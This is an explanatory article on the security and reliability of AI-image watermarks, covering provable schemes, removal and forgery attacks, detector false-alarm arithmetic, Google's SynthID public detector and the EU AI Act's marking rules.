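In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) prove a limit on every efficient attacker within a defined game, whereas testing can only rule out attacks that somebody tried. The attacker collects marked and unmarked samples and sends the detector a batch of queries, all chosen in advance. The attacker then receives a new marked sample and may add a change of length at most ε. They show that the attacker's chance of removing the mark is at most negligibly higher than that of someone who adds random noise of length √2 × ε.

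Their scheme hides the mark with two secret rotations of the starting noise, one permanent and one new for each image, and each protects half of the dimensions. The attacker may learn which directions belong to which half, but not how the mark is arranged within either, so their best attack is to put the whole budget ε into one half. Random noise spreads evenly across both halves, so noise of length L puts only about L/√2 into each. It therefore needs a length of about √2 × ε to do the same damage to one half.

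The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The pseudorandom functions and codes that generate the secrets are secure.
- The first half of the mark tolerates a larger share of errors than the second. The gap must exceed √(ln d · ln ln d / d), where d is the number of dimensions. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, with d = 16,384, that is about 3.7 percentage points.
- The attacker chooses all queries before seeing any answers. Lee and Chang sketch how an attacker who adapts each query to the last answer might get further, and leave a defence to future work.
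- The size of a change is its length in the space of starting noise, not in pixels.

The last assumption matters most for attacks like those of 2024. Adversarial compression changes the finished picture and tries to keep it looking the same, but it doesn't limit how far the recovered starting noise moves. Lee and Chang also exclude from their proof attacks that exploit errors in recovering the noise from the picture. The theorem compares the attacker only with random noise, so a scheme could satisfy it and still be easy to defeat if a modest amount of noise removed the mark. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much noise the scheme tolerates.

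In those experiments, the detector found the mark in 93% of Stable Diffusion 2.1 images after JPEG compression at quality 50, and in 96% after fairly strong Gaussian noise. The mark also survived a regeneration attack at three strengths, and an attack designed for this family of watermarks was about as effective as random noise. Each test used only 100 images, and none used a surrogate key.

An earlier scheme also had a proof, but it assumed that attackers never query the detector. When Lee and Chang dropped that assumption in a simulation, their attack recovered the scheme's secret rotation with about 268 million queries, in roughly 23 hours on five GPUs.

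## What do the results mean for tracing AI images?

Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 images. Half came from a generator that watermarks its output, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the other half. The table compares two cases. In the first, nobody has tampered with the images, and the detector finds 99% of the watermarked ones. In the second, somebody has attacked every watermarked image, and the detector finds only 6.3%, the highest detection rate for any of the five methods Lukas and colleagues tested.

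| | Detector finds 99% | Detector finds 6.3% |
|---|---|---|
| From the marked generator, flagged | 4,950 | 315 |
| From the marked generator, not flagged | 50 | 4,685 |
| Other images, flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Other images, not flagged | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Chance that an unflagged image came from the marked generator | 1% | 49% |
| Chance that a flagged image did | 99% | 86% |

Without running the detector, the newsroom would put the chance at 50%. In the first case, a missing watermark is strong evidence because it cuts the chance to 1%. In the second, it cuts the chance only to 49%, so the newsroom learns almost nothing.

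Real attackers wouldn't process every image. If they attack one marked image in ten, the detector still finds about 90% of marked images, and an unflagged image has about a 9% chance of having come from the marked generator. That average is misleading because about 91% of the marked images the detector misses are attacked ones. Attackers pick the pictures they want people to believe, which are the ones a newsroom most wants to check.

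A picture without the mark also isn't necessarily a photograph. The "other images" in the table may include output from any generator that doesn't use this watermark.

### How much is a positive result worth?

Removal attacks reduce the number of correct detections but don't change the number of false alarms. Even in the second case, 315 of the 365 flagged images (86%) came from the marked generator, so a flag is still evidence of an image's origin. But that percentage depends on half the images being marked. If only one image in 100 is marked, a detector that finds 99% of them raises 99 correct flags and 99 false ones per 10,000 images, so half the flags are correct. If all the marked images have been attacked, only about 6% of the flags are correct.

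A lower false-alarm rate helps a lot. If the rate were 0.1% and the detector still found 99% of the marked images, about 91% of the images it flagged in the same collection would be marked. Google's tests suggest that this is achievable when nobody is attacking. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo 2026) reports that SynthID-O, the version of Google's watermark for partner companies, had a detection rate of 99.72% at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, measured under the worst of a set of ordinary edits.

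False alarms also add up across detectors. Someone who doesn't know which company's generator might have made an image has to try several companies' detectors. With ten detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate and unrelated errors, an unmarked photograph has nearly a 10% chance of setting off at least one.

These calculations don't cover forgery, because even a false-alarm rate of one in a million only measures how often a detector flags an image by accident. It doesn't protect against someone who triggers the detector deliberately. Gowal and colleagues name forgery and removal as an attacker's main aims. A forger puts a watermark on a picture that the provider's generator never made, for example to get people to dismiss a genuine and embarrassing photograph as AI-made.

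Google's team describes two defences against forged watermarks. They make each watermark depend on the content of its image, so that a mark copied from one picture should not work on another. A provider can also store a fingerprint of each image it generates, which is a short numerical summary that survives small edits. It then accepts a watermark only if the image also matches a stored fingerprint. But fingerprints cost money to store, and false matches become more common as the database grows, so a provider may have to delete fingerprints older than a cut-off date. A forged mark on a picture from before that date would then be harder to expose.

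Even a correctly detected watermark can mislead people about how much of an image is AI-generated. Google told the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that its watermark can't show whether AI made a whole image or only changed an existing one, according to the charity's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*. A real photograph with one corner retouched by AI may carry the same watermark as an image made entirely by AI.

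### SynthID and its public detector

SynthID is the largest watermarking system with a published account of its security. Rijo reports that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. Gowal and colleagues describe attackers by their aims, access and resources. Besides removing or forging a watermark, an attacker may want to steal the watermarking model, find the secrets used to encode the message, or alter the message so that the image points to the wrong source. An attacker's access can range from sending images to a service to having all of the model's parameters.

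They expect attackers to use adversarial examples, surrogate models, and regeneration (rebuilding a picture with another generative model). The two 2024 attacks fit this list. Adversarial noising uses a surrogate model to calculate an adversarial example, and adversarial compression uses one to tune a kind of regeneration.

To defend against attacks, Google's team trains the encoder and decoder on many kinds of edited image, and training may include deliberate attacks on the decoder. The team wants the same prompt and random seed to always produce the same marked image, because an attacker could otherwise generate a picture twice and compare the marks. It can also leave some images unmarked, such as nearly uniform ones. The team considers perfect security impossible and aims to make attacks by outsiders "computationally infeasible at scale".

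The SynthID paper's section on security doesn't give a success rate for any attack. It states that SynthID withstands weak, off-the-shelf regeneration models such as autoencoders, but that is a much easier test than an autoencoder tuned against the watermark. An outsider would struggle to repeat the 2024 attack exactly, because SynthID's design is secret and they couldn't run its key generation themselves. However, Hu and colleagues succeeded with surrogate decoders from different watermarking methods, which suggests that this kind of secrecy gives only partial protection.

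Secrecy also gets harder to maintain as more companies use a watermarking system. A partner that can run the encoder has versions of the same image with and without the watermark, and Gowal and colleagues say such pairs make attacks significantly easier. In April 2026, Google denied a claim that someone had reverse-engineered its SynthID watermark.

Google opened its detector to the public on 7 October 2026. The standalone site lets people check whether content came from Google's AI or from its partners' tools (Kohli 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). According to Kitson (2026), in *Google's AI content detector now available to the public*, the site is available worldwide in English, whereas an earlier version was for media professionals.

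Google's AI detection site can read marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow (Simons 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Previously, people had to ask Google's Gemini chatbot about Google's images and use OpenAI's site for OpenAI's.

*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) explains that, according to the detector site's guidance, a result of "not detected" doesn't rule out AI. The file may come from a generator without SynthID, or heavy editing may have damaged the signal. The guidance also says that the detector flags unmarked content in very rare cases, and it recommends looking for more than one piece of evidence. The documents that Rijo examined contain no accuracy figures for the site.

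Even very rare false alarms can affect a lot of pictures. Google says people make a million verification requests a day across its products. If most of those files were unmarked, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce close to 1,000 wrong flags a day.

Two weeks after the launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. The denials don't prove the labels wrong, because someone can edit a picture with an AI tool without realising it, or post one without knowing it was edited that way. Still, Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests it found something to fix. Five cases aren't enough to calculate an error rate, but they show how a false alarm can damage someone's reputation.

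Other errors seem to arise between the detector and the user. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini several times about one doctored photo. The chatbot first reported signs of Google's AI tools, but in the third test it said that Google's AI had not made the image. In July, Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini appeared to mix up SynthID results for different files in a single chat. The watermark may be intact and the chatbot may be relaying the results badly, which would still mislead users but should be less of a problem on a dedicated site.

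### Does a public detector help attackers?

The attack by Lukas and colleagues never uses the watermark detector, so denying the public access to the detector would not have stopped it. Doing so would also have prevented anyone who wants to check an image from using the detector.

Opening the detector to the public does help other attackers, such as those who use the query attack that Jiang and colleagues studied. Google's daily limits and its ban on bulk checks by software slow that attack. Such limits are probably enough to stop the largest attacks. Lee and Chang's simulated attack on another scheme used about 268 million queries. At the current rate, Google would take most of a year to receive that many verification requests from all its users.

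Query limits do much less against an attacker who needs only a few queries. The attacker in the 2024 paper had no way to check whether an attack tuned on a surrogate key had worked against the real one. With a public detector, the attacker can check with one query and try another attack if the first fails. In the 2024 NeurIPS contest, teams could check their scores at most five times a day and had no other feedback, but the winners still removed nearly all the watermarks.

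For most providers, a public detector is probably worth the risk, because a watermark that only the company can read is of little use to a newsroom. But a provider with a public detector should assume that attackers can use it to check whether their attacks worked, and should test its watermark against attackers who do.

### What does EU law require?

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way and to make them detectable as AI-generated. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as current technology allows, and providers may take costs into account.

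The obligation began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

The article doesn't specify what "robust" means in practice. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) gives more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary and isn't conclusive evidence that a company complies with the law. In the Code, "will" marks measures that signatories must carry out, while "encouraged" and "may" mark optional ones.

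In most cases, signatories must use two layers of marking. One is signed metadata, a record in the file that AI made or changed the image. The provider signs the record with a private cryptographic key, so anyone can verify who signed it and whether it has changed since. The other is an imperceptible watermark. One layer is enough for plain text, which can't carry metadata, and for some closed products whose output can't leave the device. A provider can also use a single technique if it can prove to the authorities that the technique works at least as well as the two layers.

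Signed metadata is hard to forge without the private key, but screenshots don't keep it and some platforms strip it on upload. A watermark stays in the pixels, so using both should catch many more images in ordinary circulation than either would alone. Adding metadata does little to stop someone who wants to remove the marks, because it is trivial to strip and only the watermark is then left to remove. A checker also can't require both layers as a defence against forgery, because honest copies often lose their metadata.

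Measures 2.1, 3.3 and 4.2 are relevant to whether a provider must test its watermark against deliberate removal. Measure 2.1 mainly covers access to the detector. Signatories must provide one, free of charge in most cases, and open it to the public if the public may see the images. They can't limit the number of free requests from groups including the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions. This helps verification, but it prevents signatories from applying daily limits like Google's to those groups. The detector may also be downloadable software, which would let an attacker run unlimited checks.

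Measure 3.3, which contains the testing duty, requires signatories to maintain the performance of their marking and detection under both ordinary changes and deliberate attacks, as far as technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. They must ensure robustness to ordinary changes such as compression, cropping and printing, and ensure that someone *assesses* robustness to deliberate attacks such as copying, removal, regeneration and modification.

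The Code requires some testing against deliberate attacks, such as removal, but it lets the signatory decide which attacks are plausible and sets no minimum score. A provider could test only an off-the-shelf autoencoder, and four of the five methods in the 2024 paper would have looked safe in that test. All four failed once Lukas and colleagues tuned the autoencoder. The measure doesn't mention attackers who know the watermarking algorithm and build a surrogate key.

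The wording also fits forgery better than removal. Signatories must measure robustness to malicious behaviour by whether their system can verify "marking integrity", meaning whether somebody has tampered with a mark to misrepresent an image's origin. A successful removal may leave no mark to verify. But the measure requires the same metrics as for unaltered content, such as error rates, so a provider that takes it seriously would count missed detections after an attack.

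Measure 4.2 requires tests before a system goes on the market and regularly afterwards. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories use internal benchmarks and industry best practice. They can bring in independent experts to attack the system, but they don't have to. Regulators can ask for documentation and for access to the marking and detection systems, so they can check a weak test if they have the staff.

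Signatories to the Code must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that this is meant to save people from running every provider's detector in turn. One permitted solution is a publicly readable signpost in the image that indicates which detector to use. A checker who follows it runs one test instead of ten, so there is only one chance of a false alarm. Because attackers can read the signpost too, the Code requires safeguards against its misuse.

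### Are watermarks worth relying on?

The best argument for watermarks is that many people who spread fakes don't remove the watermarks. In July 2026, a fake picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed circulated widely until the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the mark had survived screenshots. In September, a SynthID mark showed that a fake picture of the British home secretary was made with OpenAI's tools, according to Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026).

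Both pictures misled people, so watermarks can catch misleading images as well as harmless ones from honest users. Whoever made the pictures presumably didn't know about the watermark or didn't try to remove it. Some other uses give hardly anyone a reason to attack the watermark. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run over web pages and training data at very large scale, where finding most AI images is useful even if a few are missed.

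It's hard to know how often watermarks fail to catch a fake. When somebody successfully removes the mark, the detector treats the picture like any other unmarked image, so fact-checkers can't report the failure. The McConnell and Mahmood cases show that watermarks sometimes work on misleading pictures, but not how often.

The alternative is software that tries to recognise AI images without a watermark, but it also makes many mistakes. For the media-rating company NewsGuard, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five leading tools on 15 authentic news photographs. The tools labelled them AI-generated 13.33% of the time, and one tool was wrong on 40%. The sample is small, but a false-alarm rate near that level makes a positive result much weaker evidence than one from a well-calibrated watermark detector.

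Watermarks are a poor way to trace images from someone who intends to deceive and prepares for it. Lukas and colleagues needed a few GPU-hours at most to prepare for the published methods they attacked, and they could then use a tuned autoencoder on any number of images. Many deceivers won't need an attack, since they can use a generator that adds no watermark.

The distinction between careless and determined users may also disappear. Tuning an autoencoder to remove a watermark now takes a researcher's skill, but if one already tuned for a popular watermark became easy to find, people with no technical knowledge could run it. Lukas and colleagues kept their code private, and the Code forbids signatories from selling or promoting tools made to get around the markings, but neither step restricts anyone else.

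Once people are used to seeing AI labels on watermarked pictures, they may assume that an unlabelled picture is genuine. Removing the watermark from a fake would then make it more convincing than if there were no labelling. A platform can avoid some of this risk by labelling only what the detector finds, letting people contest a flag, and never presenting "not detected" as a sign of authenticity. A photographer who wants to show that a picture is real needs evidence of where it came from, such as signed metadata from the camera or the original file.
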